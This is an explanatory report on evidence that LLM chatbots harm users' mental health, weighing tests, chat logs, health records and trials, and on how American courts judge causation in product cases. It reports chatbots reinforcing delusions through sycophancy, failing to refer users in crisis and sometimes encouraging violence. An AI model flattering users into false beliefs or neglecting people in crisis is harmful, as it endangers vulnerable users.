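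*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorted 119 articles by topic and strength of evidence. It found many studies of what chatbots write, but none of whether harmful replies damage users' mental health. Six of the seven articles on psychosis were theoretical. The review left out benefits on purpose, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

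The table ranks the kinds of evidence by how much they can establish about cause, starting with the weakest.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of replies | What a chatbot writes to someone in crisis | How a real person would react |
| Case reports and chat logs | What happened to one user, and in what order | What would have happened without the chatbot |
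| Health records and surveys | Who has problems, and how often anyone notices | Whether the chatbot or the illness came first |
| Randomized trials | Whether use changes common outcomes, such as loneliness | Rare outcomes, such as suicide |
| Population studies of deaths | Whether users die more often than similar non-users | Which particular deaths the product caused |

### How chatbots answer people in crisis

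In most tests, researchers send a chatbot short invented messages and rate its replies. In the tests that Diel and colleagues reviewed, chatbots usually gave adequate safety information to someone who mentioned suicide, but they overestimated the severity of some cases and underestimated others. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reported new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer the user to help.

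Chatbots seem to do worse with psychosis. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarizes a test of three versions of ChatGPT. All three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies, though GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use. In another experiment, described by Diel and colleagues, chatbots were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user only hinted at it.

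These tests have no real user, so they can't show whether a person would ignore a bad reply or be harmed by it. Researchers also tend to start each test in a new chat. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the danger builds up over days or weeks, which a test of single replies would miss. OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations supports that argument.

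### What chat logs add

A chat log records what a user received and when. It also shows whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, which has no equivalent in drug case reports.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking, which the chatbot often encouraged or helped to develop. Because the study included only cases of reported harm, it can't show how common such conversations are, or whether chatbots write the same things to heavy users who stay well.

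*DelusionEval* (2026) took transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, cut them into 677 conversation histories, and had newer chatbots write the next reply. The newer chatbots still behaved in ways typical of these spirals. An experiment like this can show what a different chatbot would have written at a crucial moment, but not what the user would then have done.

Logs can also reveal an illness that nobody knew about. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). The log alone can't show whether having a chatbot to confide in made it easier for her to hide these thoughts from everyone else, as it may have, or whether she would have kept them secret without it, which is equally possible.

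Medical records would help answer such questions. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford have planned a study comparing patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

### Case reports from doctors

Three reports from 2026 show how many other explanations a single case can have.

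*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department in a manic state. His chatbot had apparently backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice. But the doctors attributed the mania to drugs, so the chatbot was at most one contributor.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who believed she had special powers. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, some of which suggested that her powers were real. She also had a fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia, so doctors had to investigate physical causes too.

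The third patient, a 19-year-old man, already thought he was receiving coded messages when doctors diagnosed psychosis. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes him spending most evenings with a chatbot as his treatment faltered. Given that order of events, the chatbot could have hindered his recovery but is unlikely to have started the illness.

Collections of cases need checking before anyone counts them, because some entries may not describe patients. The numbered "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* include an expert commentary and a literature review. A larger collection, from the Human Line Project, had almost 300 cases of delusional spirals, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), which also cites reporting that linked such spirals to at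 least 14 deaths. Despite the causal claim in its title, the paper's own contribution is a mathematical model of how a flattering chatbot could lead a rational user into false beliefs. The model supports a possible mechanism but provides no data on how often this happens.

### Searches of health records

Researchers can use health records to find patients who never contacted a journalist or a lawyer. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes how researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched patient records for words such as "ChatGPT" and then read the notes. They found psychosis linked to chatbot use in 28 of the 215,712 people (about one in 7,700) who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First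 Episode* (2026).

The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64 percent of the 28 cases. It rarely seemed to have triggered new ones. Sixty-one percent of the patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29 percent of patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. People in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable, or they may use chatbots more.

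The search could find only patients whose doctors had written about chatbots, and most patients in the total did not have psychosis, so the figure of one in 7,700 does not measure the risk of chatbot psychosis.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. At a steady rate, about 16 would have come in that period, which covers 23 of the study's 40 months. GPT-4o's sycophancy might explain the excess, but so might the rapid growth in chatbot use or doctors asking about it more often.

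A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Another 32 seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to ease loneliness. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, called the harmful cases "the tip of the iceberg" and thinks chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness. The researchers stressed that they had not documented a direct causal link.

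### Do chatbots make people ill, or do ill people use chatbots?

Studies often find that heavy chatbot users are lonelier or more depressed than other people. This could be because chatbots make people unhappy or because unhappy people turn to chatbots (reverse causation).

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how using Replika, a companion chatbot, affected what people wrote on Reddit. They collected posts by 3,451 Replika users from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum, then compared the change with that among similar Reddit users. If, for example, posts about loneliness rose from 2 to 4 percent among Replika users and from 2 to 3 percent in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. They found that Replika users wrote more about loneliness, depression and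 suicidal thoughts than would be expected from the comparison group.

This method controls for differences between the groups that stay constant, such as a lifelong tendency to depression, but not for a new problem that begins around the time someone starts using the chatbot. For example, someone whose marriage has just ended may join Replika and write about loneliness, both because of the breakup.

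Studies that survey the same people more than once have had mixed results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. But Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, while dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

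There is also direct evidence that people at risk seek out these products. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* found that users of a mental health chatbot screened positive for suicidal thoughts more often than patients in other outpatient and online care. Most of the users who screened positive were already receiving psychiatric care.

An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose 2 percent of a population is in crisis and has a yearly suicide rate of 200 per 100,000, while everyone else has a rate of 5. Suppose 40 percent of people in crisis use a chatbot, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. The suicide rate would be about 12.6 per 100,000 among users and 7.9 among non-users. A chatbot with no effect on anyone would appear to raise the suicide rate by about 60 percent.

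### Randomized trials

Randomization prevents this problem, because chance decides who uses which chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports the largest trial so far, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship with some participants, and colder with others. Another 1,506 people talked to it only once.

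The chatbot's warmth made no measurable difference to participants' emotional or social health. Those assigned to discuss emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. But people who discussed their emotions for a month did no worse than people who used the chatbot once, so the emotional-topics group may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. That comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the one-conversation study.

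Kirk and colleagues found signs of growing attachment. Twenty-three percent of participants became sadder about ending conversations while liking the chatbot less. About one extra person developed this pattern for every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

Two smaller trials also found little effect:

- *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and collected over 300,000 messages. The version of the chatbot people received had no significant effect, according to Diel and colleagues, but those who chose to use it more had worse outcomes.
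- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with Replika or play word games for 21 days. Among its 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

Reverse causation could explain the result for voluntary use in the first of these trials, but heavy use could also be harmful in itself.

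Some AI products may improve users' mental health. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial at several institutions, students' loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among those using an AI wellbeing app. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot designed for mental health. Their depression and anxiety eased considerably within ten weeks. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how many would have improved anyway, as people who seek help at a low point often do.

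Results in older people are too uncertain to be useful. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 participants and found no significant effect on loneliness, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm.

None of these trials could have measured an effect on suicide. At the world suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, the chance of even one suicide among Kirk and colleagues' 3,534 participants during the month was about 1 in 40. The researchers also gave participants protections that ordinary users don't have, including monitoring their welfare.

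### How many users would die by suicide anyway?

OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. If they die by suicide at the world rate, and ChatGPT has no effect, the expected number of deaths in a year is

$$900{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 81{,}000.$$

If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1 percent, about 810 more people would die each year. Researchers could not detect this increase from case reports, because those deaths would be among 81,000 others, many of which would also follow conversations with the chatbot.

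If ChatGPT instead lowered the rate by 1 percent, about 810 fewer people would die. That benefit would be at least as hard to see, because a prevented death usually goes unreported, while a death can lead to a lawsuit and news coverage.

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to Sacra. Among that many people, the expected number of suicides is about 108,000 a year, or 300 a day. A 1 percent rise or fall would be 1,080 deaths a year.

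These totals are rough. Suicide rates differ several-fold between countries, and ChatGPT's users are not distributed in proportion to world population. Young children very rarely die by suicide and seldom use ChatGPT, which tends to make the world rate too low for its users. Older people have high suicide rates in many countries but probably use ChatGPT less, which tends to make the world rate too high. A proper estimate would multiply the number of users of each age and sex in each country by the suicide rate for that group and add the results. The expected total would be 72,000 if the right average were 6 per 100,000 and 144,000 if it were 12. This uncertainty is far larger than the effect of a 1 percent change.

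The total also can't show whether ChatGPT has caused any deaths. Suppose it caused 2,000 suicides a year and prevented 3,000. The suicide rate among users would fall, but ChatGPT would still be a but-for cause of 2,000 deaths, and the families of those who died would have good reason to blame it.

### What OpenAI's figures can show

OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Tuquero (2025) put this at 1.2 million people a week when ChatGPT had 800 million users. Applying the same old percentage to today's larger user base gives about 1.8 million, so the increase doesn't mean that users have become more distressed.

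The figure is useful for deciding how much crisis support to provide, but without a comparison group it can't show that ChatGPT causes suicidal thoughts. It is also weak evidence about deaths. At the global suicide rate, about 2,080 of the 1.2 billion users would die in an average week. Even if OpenAI's software had flagged all of them, it would have flagged roughly 870 people for each death.

OpenAI's statistics are easy to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites another estimate of 0.15 percent, for users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These users may be largely different people from those in the other estimate, and emotional attachment is not a psychiatric emergency.

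Using chatbots for emotional support is too common to be a warning sign by itself. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year.

### Violence

The evidence on violence toward others consists almost entirely of news reports, police investigations and lawsuits. Diel and colleagues' five categories of research don't include violence toward others, partly because they were reviewing harm to users' own mental health. A few of the articles they cite discuss chatbots that encouraged violence, but these are evidence only of how the chatbots replied, not of what people then did.

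The same applies to OpenAI's report in May that its model now responded more safely to signs of danger to others. The wellbeing trials didn't measure violence and would have been far too small to detect a change in killings.

Research on delusions is only indirectly relevant to violence. A chatbot that strengthens someone's belief that a neighbor is plotting against them could plausibly make an attack more likely. To show this, researchers would have to compare violence among chatbot users with delusions to violence among similar patients who don't use chatbots. Until someone does, the case for general causation is weaker for violence than for worsening delusions, which doctors have at least described in many patients.

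### The study that could settle it

The most useful study would link chatbot accounts to death registers and hospital records, then compare people who start using a chatbot with similar people who don't. It would need to be very large. Let $r$ be the yearly suicide rate among non-users and $R$ the relative risk among users. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, researchers would have to follow roughly

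$$n = \frac{7.85\,(1 + 1/R)}{r\,(\ln R)^2}$$

people in each group for a year. With $r$ at 9 per 100,000, this gives:

| If chatbots raise the suicide rate by | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 100% | 270,000 |
| 50% | 880,000 |
| 20% | 4.8 million |
| 10% | 18 million |
| 1% | 1.75 billion |

A study covering one large country could therefore detect a 20 percent rise. No study could detect a 1 percent rise within a year, because each group would need more people than use ChatGPT. Researchers could get answers sooner by counting emergency visits for self-harm, which are much more common than suicides, though a product might affect the two differently.

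A larger study would not by itself rule out reverse causation. To do that, researchers would need each person's psychiatric history from before they began using the chatbot, and even then they could miss a crisis that no doctor had recorded, like Sophie Rottenberg's. A sudden change that affects only some users offers a better comparison. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, but 18-year-olds, who are otherwise much like 17-year-olds, could continue. If self-harm then fell among the company's 17-year-old users but not among its 18-year-olds, the restriction would be a likely reason.

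A company could randomly give some users a revised safeguard before others and compare the two groups' later hospital visits. This would be ethical as long as nobody knew whether the new version was safer and nobody received less protection than before. The trial would measure the effect of the safeguard, but not of chatbots in general.

For any of these studies, researchers would need data that only the companies hold:

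- when each person started and stopped using the chatbot, and for how long each day
- which version they used, and when it changed
- their age and country
- which safeguards were active, and when they were triggered
- enough identifying information for a trusted third party to match accounts with health records

The last item raises the hardest privacy problem because it would link people's private conversations to their medical histories. The third party could match the records, remove the names and give researchers only counts of messages and warning signs. Nobody would have to read the conversations for an initial comparison of death rates.

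## When will a court accept case reports as proof of causation?

American courts seldom accept case reports alone as proof that a product can cause an injury. In three federal appeals between 2001 and 2005, people who had strokes or heart attacks after taking a drug or supplement lost because their experts had little stronger evidence than case reports. Young people suing social media companies have had more success, largely because their experts could cite many published studies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Instagram and YouTube had harmed one of them.

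### The judge as gatekeeper

Jurors usually can't work out for themselves whether a drug causes strokes, so the person suing needs an expert to testify. If the judge excludes that testimony, no evidence of causation remains and the company wins without a trial.

For decades, many American courts asked only whether an expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to ask whether the testimony was reliable. They can consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the court added that a judge may reject an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide.

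Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires an expert's testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. Judge Morgan Christen (2025) explained in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* that many judges had nonetheless let jurors decide whether an expert had enough facts. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required whoever offers the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. Christen held that judges should not presume that an expert's testimony is admissible.

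When deciding whether to admit an expert's testimony, the judge applies the more-likely-than-not standard to the expert's reasoning. If the judge admits the testimony, the jury applies the same standard to the cause of the injury and may still disbelieve the expert.

California has its own rule, set in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a dispute over a dental implant company's lost profits. As Judge Carolyn Kuhl summarized it in *Social Media Cases* (2025), a judge must exclude an expert opinion that is speculative, that relies on the wrong kind of material or that the material doesn't support, but must not choose between competing experts.

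California appeals courts reached different conclusions in two cases where expert testimony on causation had been excluded. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's fatal non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. The trial judge excluded his experts because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that cancer. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose because researchers have not finished studying it. In the *Onglyza* cases (2023), an expert relied on one trial that found more hospitalizations for heart failure among users of a diabetes drug. The trial's investigators had warned that the result could be a false positive, and the expert had ignored other studies that found no link. The appeals court upheld his exclusion.

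### The Parlodel cases

Tina Glastetter had a stroke at 36, two weeks after giving birth in 1993. She had been taking Parlodel, a drug that stops the production of breast milk. She had also smoked heavily, was overweight and suffered from migraines. Her experts believed that Parlodel narrows the arteries, which raises blood pressure and can make a blood vessel in the brain burst. In *Glastetter v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of their testimony. A year later, in *Rider v. Sandoz Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2002), another appeals court upheld the exclusion of expert testimony for two women who had suffered the same kind of stroke. Judge Paul Roney wrote the decision.

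The experts in both cases offered much the same evidence.

| Evidence | Why the judges thought it fell short |
|---|---|
| Case reports of strokes | They showed timing but did little to exclude other causes |
| Patients who stopped the drug and restarted it | There were few of them, and most had other injuries |
| Related drugs that narrow the arteries | A small chemical difference can change what a drug does |
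| Animal studies | None showed that the drug caused strokes |
| The FDA's withdrawal of approval for this use | The FDA acts on weaker proof than a court requires |

Some of the case reports were careful and ruled out several other causes. Roney objected that each described one patient outside any controlled setting, so the stroke could still have been a coincidence or had an unknown cause. He concluded that case reports alone "ordinarily cannot prove causation".

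The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions. Neither court required epidemiology, and the trial judge in *Rider* listed "a very large number of case reports" among the kinds of evidence that might have been reliable. A few reports would not be enough, because women who have taken no drug also have strokes after childbirth.

The *Glastetter* judges also thought that the pieces of evidence were no stronger together than separately. That is hard to defend as a general rule, since six independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, would have a combined ratio of about 11. But the evidence about Parlodel was not independent, because some of the medical texts the experts cited were largely summaries of case reports. *Garner* takes the more generous view that scientists normally reach a conclusion by combining findings that prove little individually.

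The appeals courts asked only whether the trial judges had stayed within their discretion, so these decisions do not establish that Parlodel is safe. Two federal judges in Alabama allowed evidence that the drug had caused a heart attack and a different type of stroke, one that results from reduced blood flow.

### A verdict that an appeals court threw out

In 2002, a jury awarded $4.1 million to four people who had taken Metabolife 356, a diet supplement containing ephedrine and caffeine, according to Halliday (2005), in *Metabolife International wins appeal over ephedra*. Three had suffered strokes and one a heart attack. The trial judge had let their experts testify, although he wrote that he lacked the scientific background to assess them. Judge Ashley Royal (2005), in *McClain v. Metabolife International, Inc*, reversed the verdict, holding that the trial judge had abandoned his duty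 as gatekeeper.

Royal distinguished between products that doctors already recognize as causing the injury and products whose effects they dispute. A smoker with lung cancer can start by proving that cigarettes caused that particular tumor, but the Metabolife users first had to prove that the supplement could cause strokes and heart attacks.

Their main expert on that question, the pharmacist James O'Donnell, testified that any amount of caffeine added to ephedrine was too much. He could not say how large a dose would hurt anyone, or how common strokes and heart attacks are among people who don't take the supplement. Without that base rate, he could not show that users had more of these events than expected. He could show only that the events came after people took the supplement, and Royal warned against assuming that a pill caused whatever followed it.

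O'Donnell also drew a stronger conclusion than the researchers he cited. One team had reviewed 140 reports of harm from similar supplements and later wrote that its study did not prove causation. Another had examined 926 complaints, 37 of them about serious heart or circulatory problems, and cautioned that it had shown only a relationship in time.

The FDA had banned supplements containing ephedra, the plant source of ephedrine, in 2004, but it had to decide only whether the supplements' risk was reasonable, not what had injured these four people.

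### Why the *Matrixx* decision did not change this

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court seemed to treat case reports more favorably. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy applied inside the nose. Doctors had told the company that some users had lost their sense of smell, but Matrixx kept forecasting strong growth without disclosing this. Investors sued for securities fraud when the share price fell. The company argued that it had nothing to disclose because there were too few reports to be statistically significant, that is, to make chance an unlikely explanation.

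The justices unanimously rejected that argument. The legal question was whether a reasonable investor would have considered the reports important, and investors care about unproven risks. Zicam accounted for about 70 percent of Matrixx's sales. Even a 20 percent chance that it destroyed the sense of smell could have justified selling the shares, because regulators might act and customers might leave. But a user suing over an injury would lose if they could show only a 20 percent chance that Zicam had caused it.

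Justice Sotomayor wrote for the court in *Matrixx* that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that isn't statistically significant. She added that the court was not defining what counts as reliable evidence of causation, and that the mere existence of reports would not always be enough even in an investor's lawsuit. The decision therefore helps someone who says a company hid its case reports, but it doesn't make those reports proof that the product caused an injury.

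### The doubling of risk

Even with a good study comparing users with non-users, a court must still decide whether the product caused a particular person's injury. As a rule of thumb, some courts conclude that it probably did if the product more than doubles the risk.

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people who don't use a product suffer some injury each year. If the relative risk among users is $RR$, then $10 \times RR$ in every 100,000 users suffer it. Ten of those injuries would have happened anyway, and the rest are due to the product. The share due to the product is

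$$\frac{10 \times RR - 10}{10 \times RR} = \frac{RR - 1}{RR}.$$

This share passes one half when the relative risk exceeds 2.

| Relative risk | Injuries per 100,000 users | Due to the product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 15 | 150 | 140 | 93% |

If a court knows nothing else about an injured user, a relative risk of 3 makes it 67 percent likely that the product caused the injury, so the user should win. With a relative risk of 1.3, the user should lose. The last row of the table is close to what a real study found for bleeding strokes and phenylpropanolamine, another diet drug. O'Donnell tried to apply that study to ephedrine, but he had no evidence that the two drugs act alike.

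When *Daubert* went back to the lower courts, a federal appeals court applied the rule to Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug. The families lost in 1995 because their experts could not show that the drug had doubled the risk of birth defects. Other courts treat evidence of a doubled risk as helpful but not essential.

The formula counts only extra injuries, so it leaves out those that a product makes happen sooner. Suppose a drug causes 10 people to have heart attacks at 65 instead of 70, and also causes three more heart attacks. Over a lifetime the relative risk is 1.3, and the formula attributes 3 of the 13 heart attacks to the drug, although the drug contributed to all of them. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have made this objection since the 1980s.

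The formula also blames a product for nothing if it prevents more injuries than it causes, as chatbots might with suicides.

The relative risk is also an average, so it may not apply to the person suing. A product with an overall relative risk of 1.3 might triple the risk for its heaviest users. But the study may also be wrong. A relative risk of 2.5 is poor evidence if the users were already sicker than the comparison group.

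Finally, under this rule a company pays for none of its users' injuries if its product has a relative risk of 1.9 and causes 47 percent of them, but pays for all of them if the relative risk is 2.1 and the product causes 52 percent. Any all-or-nothing standard of proof creates an abrupt change like this, and if statistics are the only evidence, a threshold of one half leads to the fewest wrong verdicts.

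A strict rule that exposure must double the risk would have excluded the expert's testimony in *Garner*. He estimated that exposure like the father's would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers in a million people. About 20,000 in a million Americans develop non-Hodgkin's lymphoma during their lives, so even if every extra cancer were of that type, the relative risk would be only about 1.2. The appeals court still held that a jury should hear his testimony. But railroad workers suing their employer face an easier test of causation than most plaintiffs, so the case may not help someone suing over an ordinary product.

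### Ruling causes in and out

Doctors who testify about one patient usually rely on a differential etiology. They list the possible causes of the illness (ruling causes in), then eliminate those that don't fit the patient (ruling them out) and consider what remains. Courts often call this a differential diagnosis, although strictly speaking a diagnosis identifies the disease, not its cause.

A claim that fails the doubling rule can still succeed with this method. Suppose 100 people fall ill after taking a drug with a relative risk of 1.3, so the drug caused about 23 of the cases. If a test shows that an infection caused 60 of the other 77, 40 unexplained cases remain. The drug caused 23 of those 40, or about 58 percent, so a patient who tests negative for the infection has a good claim.

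The calculation only works if the drug can cause the illness. If it can't, it caused none of the 40 unexplained cases, however thoroughly the doctor rules out other causes. A differential etiology therefore assumes general causation and cannot prove it. Glastetter's experts could argue about her smoking and weight, but they failed because they had no reliable basis for including Parlodel among the possible causes.

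In *Engilis*, the expert did not reliably rule out obesity as another possible cause. Peter Engilis had sprayed the weedkiller Roundup around his homes several times a month for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert, an oncologist who had never met him, first dismissed obesity because a fact sheet described Engilis as "negative" for it. Medical records showed a body mass index of about 33, above the obesity threshold of 30. The oncologist then conceded that he couldn't say whether Engilis was obese. He testified instead that obesity does not cause this kind of cancer, citing his own experience and an article he had found on Google the night before.

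Christen upheld the expert's exclusion, which ended the case. She did not require experts to eliminate every other possible cause, and an expert may say that several causes could have contributed. But an expert who rejects a possible cause must give a scientific reason in the written report. Overlooking a possible cause can also get an expert's opinion excluded. When another Roundup expert ignored three of the four pesticides in a patient's records, a judge in the Northern District of California wrote that this would usually be enough to exclude the opinion.

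An expert who blames a product for a suicide would face the same demands. The list of possible causes will often include depression, alcohol or a recent loss, and the expert would have to explain either why these were not causes or why the product also made a difference.

### Experts in the social media cases

Thousands of young people, families and school districts have sued social media companies, claiming that addictive design damaged young users' mental health. These lawsuits are the closest guide to how courts will treat chatbot cases, because they also blame software for psychological harm. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the cases in California's state courts, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal ones.

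In September 2025 Kuhl allowed ten of the plaintiffs' eleven experts on general causation to testify (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). They relied on much more than case reports. Gary Goldfield, for example, had reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and applied Bradford Hill's considerations to them.

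The companies' main objection involved Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. They argued that the experts could not separate the effects of design, such as endless scrolling and notifications, from the effects of the posts. One expert, the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, could not name a study in which two groups saw the same posts with different features. Kuhl replied that an expert on general causation only has to show that the design can cause harm, and does not have to rule out that the posts can too.

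She added that many studies had found harm regardless of what young people were viewing, which suggested that the design caused it. That inference is weak, because a study that ignores content does not control for it, and most of the teenagers may have been seeing similar harmful posts. But Kuhl was deciding only whether jurors could hear the experts, and the companies could point this out at trial. They could also raise a 2024 National Academies report, which had found too little evidence that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

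At one hearing, Kuhl also asked whether users could testify that social media had caused some of their own distress even if she excluded every expert on general causation, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress*. In federal litigation over Lipitor, a court had not let patients testify that the cholesterol drug had caused their diabetes. But people know more about why they are upset than about why they have diabetes, and California juries can already award damages for emotional distress without hearing an expert. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* reported that a lawyer for the companies insisted at a later hearing that only an expert can identify the medical cause of a physical injury.

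Gonzalez Rogers also admitted much of the plaintiffs' expert testimony, under the stricter federal rule. Lawyers at Hollingsworth LLP, a firm that defends companies, argue that the 2023 amendment was meant to end this kind of leniency. In March 2026 she also excluded key opinions from the companies' experts, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026).

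### The first Los Angeles verdict

The first trial in Kuhl's court concerned Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and later developed depression and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled shortly before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

Jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Huamani and Ortutay in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. They answered yes to all seven questions about each company. They found that both companies had been negligent in designing or running their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. They also found that the companies knew their platforms could be dangerous to minors, and that their failure to warn adequately had contributed to the harm, Newsday reported.

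The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta and 30 percent from YouTube. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026).

Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported Meta's response that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Jurors could accept that it is complex and still find Meta liable, because a substantial factor does not have to be the only cause. They also did not have to decide how much social media raises the risk of depression in other teenagers.

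The jury voted ten to two on every question, according to Good Morning America. A California civil verdict needs only nine of twelve votes. Federal civil verdicts normally have to be unanimous, so the same vote would not have produced a verdict in federal court.

Meta and YouTube asked for a new trial or a judgment in their favor. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reported Meta's argument that Section 230 protected it because the young woman had become addicted to other people's posts, not to the platform. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that a Los Angeles judge refused the companies' requests on June 9. Both companies had appealed by mid-July. An appeals court can still overturn such a verdict if it thinks the jury should not have heard the experts, as the Metabolife case shows.

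Kuhl has also let the companies tell later juries about other possible causes. In April she refused to exclude evidence of matters as sensitive as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Such evidence can be painful for the plaintiff, but jurors need to know what else happened to the plaintiff to judge whether a platform made a difference.

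### What internal documents can prove

Plaintiffs often hope that a company's own files will make up for missing studies. Glastetter argued that Novartis doctors had admitted in memos to each other that Parlodel caused strokes. The judges read the full memos and found that the doctors had only wanted more tests to see whether there was a link. Doctors can want to investigate a possible danger without admitting that it exists, and a court that treated this as an admission would give companies a reason not to investigate.

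Kuhl allowed internal documents a limited role. Goldfield could tell jurors that the companies' research agreed with his own conclusions, but not what the companies "knew or should have known", because he had no expertise in that. Bagot could not testify about what the companies intended. Jurors can draw their own conclusions about knowledge and intent from the documents.

An email in which an engineer worries about endless scrolling may help show that a company was careless, but it is weak evidence of causation. A company's report on its own randomized test of a feature would be stronger evidence of causation than anything the experts had in the Parlodel cases.

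## How do courts treat a suicide that followed chatbot use, and what do safeguards prove?

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, so families usually could not win damages from someone whose carelessness had contributed to it. Nevada and Washington State have recently moved away from that rule, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue over the suicide of her son, who had used a chatbot. No court appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused a suicide. Safeguards can help show that a company knew of a danger and could have reduced it, but a family must still show that a working safeguard would probably have prevented the death.

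### The traditional rule and its exceptions

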